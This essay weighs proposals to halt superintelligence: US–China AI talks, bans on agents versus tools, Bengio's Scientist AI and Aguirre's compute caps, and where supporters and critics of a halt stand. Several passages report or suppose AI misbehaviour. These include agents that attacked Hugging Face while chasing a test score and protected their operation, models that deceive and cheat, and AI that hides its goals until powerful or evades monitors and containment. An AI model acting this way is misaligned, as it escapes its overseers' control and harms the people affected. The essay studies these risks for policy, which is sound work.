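The United States and China have been talking about AI since September 2026, but nothing they have announced would stop its development. According to a statement by China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the two countries agreed during trade talks that month to establish an AI dialogue. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it and had already held a first session. The countries also agreed to hold another by the end of November and to set up a communication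 channel for AI incidents.

The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "SI" is what others commonly call AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains. Before his September summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

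China's statements mostly concern misuse and loss of control. In China's account of the September talks, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Xi also said in Washington that AI must remain under human control, and he repeated this when he met Trump in Shenzhen in November (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Neither danger requires AI to have goals, and Xi's phrase does not specify how people might lose control.

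Bessent has named more specific dangers. He said future talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable autonomous agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The first danger comes closest to the premise that AI has goals, but an agent could be uncontrollable while pursuing a task that somebody gave it, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. A government facing a similar attack on its own networks would want to hear from the other side quickly, whether or not the agents had goals of their own.

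In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the countries to share good ways to test advanced models before release. The US administration has a separate domestic accord with AI companies that addresses how models behave. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December those companies agreed to announce controls to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways".

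The most definite understanding between the two presidents concerns military use. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement guards against a war started by a machine's error, a danger that does not depend on AI having goals. But it restricts only how commanders use AI, so both countries could keep to it while building superintelligence as fast as they liked.

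Trump went a little further on 20 November, when he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI because it "may be too super". He had previously argued that regulation would hold back American innovation. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about the guardrails or when the two countries would negotiate them.

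The United States and China have continued to compete. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect this competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China called this "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. A government that believed nobody could win the race might still restrict a rival's chips, but it would have little reason to want its own laboratories to stay ahead.

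Sharing test methods might eventually change those beliefs. If both countries found the same dangerous behaviour in similar tests of their models, their estimates of *q* might both rise, making mutual restraint more attractive. The incident channel could provide further evidence if each side reported its failures honestly. But neither arrangement would let one country check what the other was training, which a government would need to do before it stopped its own projects.

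## Whether a ban on goal-directed systems alone would be enough

Governments that reject a ban on all superintelligence might accept a narrower one. If the danger comes from AI pursuing goals, a treaty could ban superhuman agents, which act to bring about outcomes, but allow superhuman tools, which only answer questions. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a rule like this but objects that people will build agents anyway.

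The two best-developed versions of this idea come from people who also support FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, proposes rules that are strictest for autonomous systems. Yoshua Bengio proposes a way to build a powerful AI that has no goals. Neither thinks that tools make other restrictions unnecessary.

### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, but it is neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, is highly capable but narrow. A system that only answered hard questions on any subject would be general and capable but passive. Aguirre wants developers to keep building systems like these, which he calls "Tool AI". He does not claim that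 they are all safe, and likens the difference between tools and agents to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger.

For systems that combine all three properties, he would begin with liability, because governments could change liability law faster than they could set up a regulator. Developers would be strictly liable, so a victim would not have to prove negligence, and in some cases individuals could face criminal charges. A developer who showed that a system was weak, narrow or passive would face only ordinary liability. Licensing would come later, and developers of the most capable systems would have to provide quantitative safety guarantees before starting work.

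These rules come close to a ban on agents alone, but Aguirre does not rely on them to prevent superintelligence. To do that, he proposes capping the total computing behind any AI output at 10^27 operations and the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 operations per second. The caps also apply to passive systems, so a superhuman question-answerer that exceeded either one would be illegal. Aguirre wants anything forbidden outright to be defined as crisply as possible, and computing is easier to define than autonomy.

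Aguirre's caps are generous. His limit on total computing is a thousand times MIRI's ceiling for training. He estimates that a system like GPT-4 needs between 10^15 and 10^16 operations per second to keep up with human reading and writing, so his speed limit would allow at least ten thousand times as much. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would need more than the caps allow, and he accepts that governments might have to lower them as methods improve.

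### How the Scientist AI would work

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, the means to act on the world, and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another. The "Scientist AI" they propose would be intelligent but have very limited means of acting and no goals.

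It would have two parts. A world model would propose theories that might explain the available data and estimate how likely each theory is. An inference machine would then answer questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer given question) = Σ P(theory given data) × P(answer given question and theory),

where Σ means adding up the results for every theory. For example, a researcher might ask how likely a new drug is to damage the liver. If one theory has a 70% probability and implies a 1% risk, and another has a 30% probability and implies a 20% risk, the answer is 6.7%. A system that trusted only the likelier theory would put the risk at 1%. The difference matters because Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks other systems' dangerous actions. A guardrail that allowed risks of up to 5% would block a trial of this drug, while one that trusted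 only the likelier theory would let it go ahead.

A chatbot learns to continue text that people have written, including their lies and mistakes. The Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and the sentence's truth as only one possible reason they did. Users could then ask whether a claim is true, rather than what a person would probably say about it.

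Several features of the design would help prevent the system from developing goals. Developers would train it on fixed data and never reward it for its effects on the world. It would have no memory of earlier questions. Each question would have a single correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not adjust its answers to influence people. A forecast can still affect the outcome it predicts, as an election forecast might, so users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

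The world model would also favour short theories. Each extra bit of information needed to describe a theory would halve its initial probability, so adding a hidden agenda that took ten bits to describe would make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the outset. But a goal might still arise in the neural network itself, which calculates the answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that the network would have no spare computing capacity to pursue a hidden goal, because doing so would make its predictions worse. This argument makes a hidden goal less likely but does not rule it out, and they say the question needs more research.

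Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the design. In July 2026 it released a mathematical argument that such a system would be safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a framework for AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Later that month LawZero announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing power, which LawZero called essential to training and evaluating "core components" of the Scientist AI at scale. This suggests that the case for the design was still mainly theoretical that summer.

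### The demand for systems that act

Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that customers would not be satisfied with tools. People who ask for directions want to reach a destination, and would rather not drive there themselves. Human approval also takes time. If an AI needs a minute to analyse a trade and a person needs another minute to approve it, making the AI infinitely fast would only double the speed of the process. Human involvement can eventually make the results worse. In chess tournaments where people played with computer assistance, players initially improved on the programs' choices, but from around 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes.

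Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to try next. It can also do everything a tool does by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool, provided it can learn to recognize when acting doesn't help.

Developments by 2026 support Gwern's prediction about demand. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. Developers are even building agents for scientific research, where Bengio and colleagues think agents may be unnecessary. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes a research project from the first idea to a finished paper by itself. One of its papers passed peer review at a machine learning conference workshop.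 The British funding agency ARIA has begun experimenting with AI in science. Its *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes systems, connected to automated laboratories, that design experiments, run them, process the results and start again. ARIA calls these "early shoots", so they are better evidence of what researchers want than of how much agents already do in research.

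Bengio and colleagues answer part of this argument by proposing that the Scientist AI estimate how much each possible experiment would narrow down the competing theories, and that people carry out the most informative ones. Scientists would get some of the benefit that Gwern attributes to agents, but they would work more slowly.

It is unclear how much good a ban on agents would prevent. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares think that a system without much persistence might cure Alzheimer's disease if the cure is a fairly simple drug. They are more doubtful about cancer, and they expect that curing ageing would require a persistent, goal-oriented AI.

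Gwern's argument is mostly about what people will build if they are free to choose, whereas a ban is meant to stop them from building something profitable. Strong demand for agents would make a ban on them harder to enforce, but a ban on all superintelligence would have the same problem, because superhuman tools would also be valuable. A more specific weakness of a ban on agents alone is that people who legally owned a superhuman tool could turn it into an agent.

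### Turning a tool into an agent

Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who described a tool as software that calculates the best action and displays it, and an agent as software that makes the same calculation and carries the action out. Karnofsky found this similarity reassuring because programmers can choose to have the software only display the action. But someone else with a copy of the software could make it carry the action out.

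Bengio and colleagues accept that this could happen to their design. A user could connect it to an ordinary program, like the profit-seeking one described earlier, that carries out its answers. The program could make up for the Scientist AI's lack of memory by including earlier results in each new question.

The resulting agent would pursue a goal the user chose. It might still seek resources or resist interference, and Bengio and colleagues warn that even asking a goalless system for plans could bring these risks back. The user might also create an agent without setting out to. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes good use of everything the user controls, and that the AI may be the most useful of these resources. A tool that gave honest advice might therefore recommend that the user let it act.

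As a safeguard, Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of the Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold any answer that was too likely to cause harm. This would work only while the owner kept the second copy running. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model, and that private models will spread too unless their security is very good.

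Developers might build the limits into the model itself. Aguirre suggests training it to plan only a short way ahead, or to avoid questions about what to do. His cap on running speed would also slow any agent that somebody built around the model. But he concedes it may be hard to create a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily make autonomous.

Legal superhuman tools would be a serious problem for a ban that covers only agents, because a state that wanted a superhuman agent would already have the model and would need only the program that turns it into an agent. Under a halt on all superintelligence, the state would first have to train a superhuman model, and other states might notice the data centre. *LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that developers might do better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while the tools are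 still weak. That would be reckless if weak agents were already dangerous, but better tools would make later agents more powerful, as the post argues.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can count chips and the operations those chips perform, but researchers have no accepted test for whether an AI has goals. Good behaviour during an evaluation is only weak evidence about a system's goals, and Aguirre calls it "enormously difficult" to know them from the outside.

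A treaty would also have to define what it forbids. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. Under their definition, a program that sorts images has a preference if its developer artificially gives one category twice the weight of another. A cancer-screening program that counted a missed tumour as twice as bad as a false alarm might therefore be goal-directed. It would not be dangerous, because it has little general intelligence and few ways to act, but a treaty would need to specify how much agency, general intelligence and ability to act was too much.

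Inspectors could instead check how developers had built a system. Aguirre describes chips that could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing used in a training run. An inspector could use this proof to confirm that a model had learned only from fixed data, with no rewards for its actions. This check would suit the Scientist AI, whose safety is supposed to come from its training method. The proof would be useful only if that method does prevent goals. It would not show how people used the model afterwards, because a chip performs the same arithmetic whether a person reads the answer or a program acts on it.

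Aguirre's liability rules partly avoid this problem, because developers would have to show that their systems were passive. That could work in court, where experts can examine and debate the evidence. But the rules would do little about a foreign government's secret project, and nobody could collect damages if a catastrophe killed everyone. Aguirre says that preventing risks on that scale will take regulation.

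Weak inspections matter most when governments are only moderately worried about AI, because even a slight suspicion of cheating may then end an agreement. Such suspicion might easily arise if each side could legally run superhuman models in its data centres.

### MIRI's exemptions

Scher and colleagues also want people to keep useful AI, but their exemptions depend on how broad a system's abilities are, not on whether it acts. They would allow self-driving cars, which act on their own but can do little except drive. They would forbid a Scientist AI that outperformed people on every subject, even if it had no goals.

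| System | Ban on superhuman agents alone | Aguirre's plan | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Legal | Legal under existing rules | Legal |
| Narrow, passive expert in virology | Legal | Legal, probably with stricter licensing | Legal if its training is small enough or officials judge it safe |
| Superhuman question-answerer on all subjects | Legal | Legal only if it stays under the compute caps and meets licensing rules | Illegal |
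| Superhuman agent with general abilities | Illegal | Strict liability and the toughest licensing, as well as the compute caps | Illegal |

An AI system can be dangerous without acting for itself. For example, a terrorist could use advice from a passive system with expert knowledge of virology. Aguirre is usually lenient towards narrow and passive systems, but he would make an exception for this one because of that risk.

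MIRI's agreement would probably restrict LawZero's work long before anyone had built a superhuman system, because Scher and colleagues would extend its research ban to new kinds of AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. In the long term, Bengio and colleagues want to train a general system from scratch by a new method. Governments willing to permit safe tools might have to exempt this research, because the halt could otherwise delay the evidence that such tools are possible. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt existing language models into guardrails, and this change might be small enough to stay within the agreement's limits.

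### How broad a ban the goal premise supports

If superintelligent agents would pursue goals of their own, that is a direct argument against building them. Justifying a ban on all superintelligence requires a further claim, either that people cannot keep tools separate from agents or that superhuman tools are dangerous enough by themselves to warrant one.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers cannot simply choose to make an AI a docile tool, because training it to be more effective tends to make it more driven. If they are right, the goal premise applies to intended tools as well. But Bengio and colleagues propose replacing those training methods, and the argument would be much weaker if their new method worked. Even if their Scientist AI had no goals, somebody could build an agent around it, and inspectors might not be able to tell. For someone who fears superhuman agents but trusts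 Bengio's design, these are the best reasons to include tools in a ban.

The claim that tools are dangerous by themselves does not depend on AI having goals. Bengio and colleagues warn that their own system could help people design biological weapons or produce propaganda tailored to each voter. They say that dealing with these risks will require laws and international treaties as well as technical safeguards. These dangers might justify strict control over who can use superhuman tools, but whether they justify banning the tools altogether depends on how well that control would work.

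A ban on agents alone makes sense only to someone who believes that superhuman agents would escape control, superhuman tools would not, and governments could stop people from misusing the tools or turning them into agents. Anyone who thinks AI will never have goals of its own has much less reason to single out agents. There is also little reason to exempt tools if one agrees with MIRI.

A halt could begin by banning both goal-directed systems and tools designed to have no goals, and governments could permit the tools first when they relaxed the ban. Before then, LawZero or another developer would need to show that a highly capable predictor did not develop goals, and governments would need a reliable way to detect whether anyone had connected it to a program that acted on its answers.

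## Whether supporters and opponents of a halt divide over AI goals

If the case for a halt depended entirely on the goal premise, people who accept the premise would support a halt and people who reject it would oppose one. Enough of them have published their reasons to allow a rough check.

Published reasons are imperfect evidence, because people can have motives they do not mention. Someone who signs a statement calling for a halt and talks only about jobs may still believe that AI will have goals. The position of someone who believes AI will have goals and still opposes a halt is easier to interpret, because that person must think AI having goals is not enough to justify one.

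### What the signatories of 2025 fear

Yudkowsky and Soares fit the expected pattern, since they want a halt and believe superintelligence will have goals of its own. The views of most signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* are less clear. Hardin quotes eleven signatories from outside the Future of Life Institute, and none of them predicts that superintelligence will have its own goals.

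Several supporters of a halt fear losing control of AI but don't say how it would happen. The actor Stephen Fry expects superintelligence to be a power that people could "neither understand nor control". Walter Kim, an evangelical leader, warns against building machines people cannot control and wants moral limits on the AI race. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks superintelligence would break the "operating system" of civilisation, and that controllable tools could deliver AI's benefits more safely.

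Others do not mention control. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, is concerned about dignity, justice and human rights. Prince Harry wants AI to serve people rather than replace them. Mark Beall bases his case on other people's fears, arguing that it would be imprudent not to listen when researchers warn of extinction and technology leaders build bunkers.

The institute chose these quotations for a press release that advertised the breadth of its coalition, so they are not a representative sample.

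Mary-Anne Williams, a signatory and AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, does give a reason based on goals. She writes in Asia Times that the danger is a machine that pursues its goals with great competence and no concern for human needs. In her examples, a machine told to end climate change might eliminate humans because they emit greenhouse gases, and one told to maximise happiness might trap every brain in a loop of pleasure.

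In both examples, a person sets the goal and the machine takes it too literally. Williams's fear therefore depends on AI persistently pursuing a goal, but not on it having goals that nobody gave it. Someone who expects AI to do only what users ask could share this fear.

### Expecting misaligned AI and rejecting a halt

Kraus, the Lawfare reviewer, accepts that an AI can want things but rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion, largely because he is more optimistic about alignment.

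Dario Amodei of Anthropic holds a similar position but puts more emphasis on slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for improving AI's capabilities more slowly. First, AI increasingly helps to build its successors, so it could improve too fast for people to understand the results. Second, he was alarmed by the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

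Neither reason depends on the full premise about AI goals. The agents were trying to get a test score, and automated research could move faster than its supervisors could follow even if every system followed instructions.

Amodei has also criticised the strongest form of the premise, that AI will focus obsessively on one coherent, narrow goal. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of his January 2026 essay, quotes him as calling this a "hidden assumption". A commenter replies that it is a carefully argued conclusion. In the essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that his own concerns may prove unfounded and that governments should intervene "as surgically as possible".

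He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world, and he compares studying them for alignment risks to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On this view, a delay is more useful when AI is more goal-directed, but that does not justify an indefinite delay.

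Press accounts differed on how far Amodei wanted to slow AI development. Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, reported that he favoured government-enforced pacing or a full pause, while The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, reported that he was not calling for an outright halt. The second account matches his later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely.

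Only the third reason is directly about misalignment, but the first also depends on it, because an authoritarian state would gain little from an AI it could not control. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, so his disagreement with MIRI is mostly about how hard alignment is.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on control without a halt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against drastic measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously while people stayed in charge. They expect AI's effects to take decades. Electric power barely raised productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods to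 benefit from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Their concern is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently capable AI will gain power, so they concentrate on giving it safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining that power.

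They think this is feasible because AI also makes people more capable. They doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, except where speed is decisive, as in chess. In 2025, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can measure both abilities, so evidence could overturn this part of the argument.

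Narayanan and Kapoor take their methods of control mostly from ordinary engineering. Suppose a company uses an AI to pay its suppliers. The company could give the AI access to a single bank account, stop all payments automatically once they passed a daily limit, and hold each payment for a day so that staff could cancel it. A program simpler and more reliable than the AI could flag anything unusual. Staff would not approve every invoice, because Narayanan and Kapoor think that when people must approve everything, they end up approving without looking, or their company loses business to less careful competitors.

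Companies have a commercial reason to take such precautions, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong safety record and prospered, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this incentive does not always work. It is hard to prove that a social media algorithm caused a particular harm, so social media companies have suffered much less in the market, and regulators have been slow to act.

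They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. Astronomers faced similar uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Better measurements then settled the question, which no measurement could do for the chance of a nuclear war.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system that misunderstood its orders would fail long before anyone trusted it with much. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and redesign it. This is a good answer to Williams's examples, but it is less convincing for an AI that understands what people want and behaves well until it has enough power to stop doing so. They regard such deception as an engineering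 problem, since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect it.

The Hugging Face attack is a difficult case for them. The agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had given them responsibilities, so cautious adoption offered no protection. But the attack also depended on OpenAI's failure to isolate its agents. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun attributes recent incidents mainly to engineering failures, according to bdnews24's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says it is irrelevant whether the hacks came from uncontrollable AI or from negligence, because they made the danger real either way. The distinction does matter for policy, because better containment would solve a problem caused by negligence but might only delay a system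 that kept finding new ways out.

### Why they think restrictions make society fragile

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on openly available models. They argue that such rules would be almost impossible to enforce, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and governments can easily afford the training. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would need increasingly intrusive powers. Barnett uses the same trend to argue for preparing a halt early.

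They also think nonproliferation would make failures worse. If most applications ran on a few approved models, an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it everywhere, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone stole a model, a society that had relied on keeping it secret might have no other defence. Defenders would lose access to tools for finding security flaws, while determined attackers trained their own. If only a few companies could build leading models, only their employees could study those models closely.

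Narayanan and Kapoor would instead strengthen defenses at the points where attacks do damage. Email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and suppliers can screen orders for dangerous biological materials. Governments could also fund research on risks, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report failures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up, warns that governments that neglect this work may eventually have to take more burdensome and less effective measures.

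Their last objection is that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would not accept a probability of catastrophe as a justification either, because there are no comparable past events or precise models from which to calculate one.

Some of these objections would survive even if superhuman AI had goals of its own.

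| Objection | If AI had goals of its own |
|---|---|
| People with AI tools can match any AI | Stands, since it concerns ability |
| Limits on access, monitoring and fail-safes can keep AI under control | Weakens, because the AI would have reason to evade them |
| Badly designed systems fail early tests | Weakens, because the AI might behave well to pass |
| Catastrophic misalignment is speculative | Mostly fails |
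| Governments cannot enforce restrictions | Stands, though frightened governments might try harder |
| Restrictions concentrate power and create single points of failure | Stands |
| Defenders need powerful AI | Weakens, because they might not be able to trust it |
| The state lacks justification | Weakens as the danger becomes harder to deny |

The objection about concentrated power is stronger against licensing than against a halt, because licensing would leave a few companies with the best systems. But under MIRI's agreement, defenders could not rely on having anything better than existing models.

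Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, whereas openly releasing models, which they cautiously favour, might make one harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change policy if AI stops behaving like earlier technologies.

The AI Futures Project thinks that has already become the better assumption. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it disputes, among other claims, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control can work without alignment. But not everyone who rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI supports a halt. The LessWrong post *AI Is Not Normal Technology* denies that AI is merely a tool and calls it "deeply wrong" to think people can control it without technical breakthroughs. Its author still opposes slowing work on defence, because adversaries would keep improving their means of attack.

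### Boudry and his critics

Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* is part of an exchange with three biologists and AI scholars who warned in the journal PNAS about AI that evolves. They argue that governments should apply the precautionary principle and restrict the technology before the danger is certain, because many serious experts fear a catastrophe.

Boudry objects that this principle counts the risks of a new technology but ignores the harm of doing without it. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. This objection would apply even if AI had goals. But he makes an exception for irreversible catastrophes, and says that if the worried experts are right, even immortality would not be worth the risk. He is not convinced, largely because he thinks they misunderstand what goals are, so his view of how much caution is reasonable depends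 heavily on the goal premise.

Boudry's opponents say that deception already emerges during training and that AI might use it to gain leverage over people. Boudry replies that a deceiver must have something at stake. Misleading wing markings help a moth survive and pass on its genes, he argues, but a chatbot gains nothing by misleading a user. This may show that "deception" is the wrong word, but it offers little comfort to the person misled. Boudry concedes that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

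They also point out that people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, because nobody will understand how it works. Boudry answers that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But breeders could watch their dogs in the conditions the dogs would live in, which developers cannot safely do with a system able to overpower them.

Boudry also sides with Séb Krier of Google in a dispute with the AI Futures Project. Krier complained that the project's scenario assumes AI abilities will come in a single entity with drives of its own. The project replied that it expects many AI systems with many different goals, and that developers talk about AI's motivations because this helps predict its behaviour. Boudry rightly thinks the first reply misses the point, since Krier was questioning whether even one system would be coherent enough to count as an agent. The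 second reply is stronger, although talk of motives could help predict what a system does within a task without revealing any goal that lasts beyond the task.

Readers of Boudry's post raised the same issue. One observed that AI agents already pursue goals for about an hour, that the length of the tasks they can manage doubles roughly every seven months, and that agents with lasting identities will probably follow. This is only suggestive, because managing longer tasks is not the same as having a lasting identity. The same reader argued more convincingly that someone who considers such agents unlikely but uniquely dangerous could agree that nobody should build them. Another reader argued that the Hugging Face agents protected their operation without malice or consciousness, much as Hinton's reasoning about subgoals would predict.

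### The calls of 2026

Employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Their request is closer to Barnett and Scher's Off Switch than to a halt. *Pacing the Frontier*, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much faster AI would then improve.

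That reason holds whether or not AI has goals, which may have made the letter easier to sign. A copy of the signatory list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries from the day of publication, some of them anonymous. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories a few days later, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

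Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said society might need time to "harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor also want a more resilient society, but without slowing AI.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for restraint on 30 November. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes their argument that even an AI designed to follow instructions could become hard to control if people could no longer understand its decisions. If such a system redesigned a country's power grid in ten thousand steps that no engineer could follow, the government could accept or reject the design but could not judge whether it was good. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with new safeguards before each threshold. On the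 same day, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Scientists worried about loss of control have also proposed measures well short of a halt. In October, about 400 of them, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and record serious incidents, bdnews24 reports. They wanted developers to initially isolate advanced models from outside networks. Someone who blamed the recent attacks on poor engineering could also support that measure.

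Campaigners found all this inadequate. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls at the United Nations for pacing but said the situation required practical solutions. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". In November about a hundred people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to demand a treaty between the United States and China, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, said he feared that companies would build an AI that could endanger humanity before his niece learned to talk.

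Other campaigners emphasise harms that people cause with AI. In Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, online creators call for a global slowdown through international agreements. They say AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it, but their examples include scams, deepfakes, undermined elections, surveillance and artists competing with copies of themselves. Barrett reports that Senator Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence and set up a federal department of AI. On 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and called for a pause in advanced development, citing threats to the economy, society and humanity's future (Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026)).

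Many objections to slowing down also have little to do with whether AI has goals. Alberto reports that Trump responded to Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

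### Where people end up

The table sorts people by the reasons they have given publicly. Bengio appears in the top row because he argues that superintelligent agents could escape human control, even though he thinks a system without goals is possible.

| | Supports a halt or prohibition | Rejects a halt or supports only narrower measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes seriously that AI may pursue goals of its own** | Yudkowsky and Soares; Bengio | Kraus; Amodei, who doubts that AI will have one obsessive goal |
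| **Doubts this or gives other reasons** | Robinson, Prince Harry and Gordon-Levitt; Sanders | Narayanan and Kapoor; Boudry, who supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents |

If people's views on a halt followed from their views on goals, the top right and bottom left cells would be empty. Kraus and Amodei are good evidence that accepting the goal premise is not enough to make someone support a halt. Both have considered the danger of misaligned AI at length, and they reject a halt mainly because they think people can manage that danger.

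The evidence in the bottom left cell is weaker because the people there mostly leave goals out of their arguments. None of them says that superintelligence will have no goals and that governments should stop it anyway. Altman and Brockman come close when they warn about AI that follows instructions, but they propose limits rather than a halt. A survey could ask the signatories of the 2025 statement whether they would still want a prohibition if researchers showed that superintelligence would only do what people told it.
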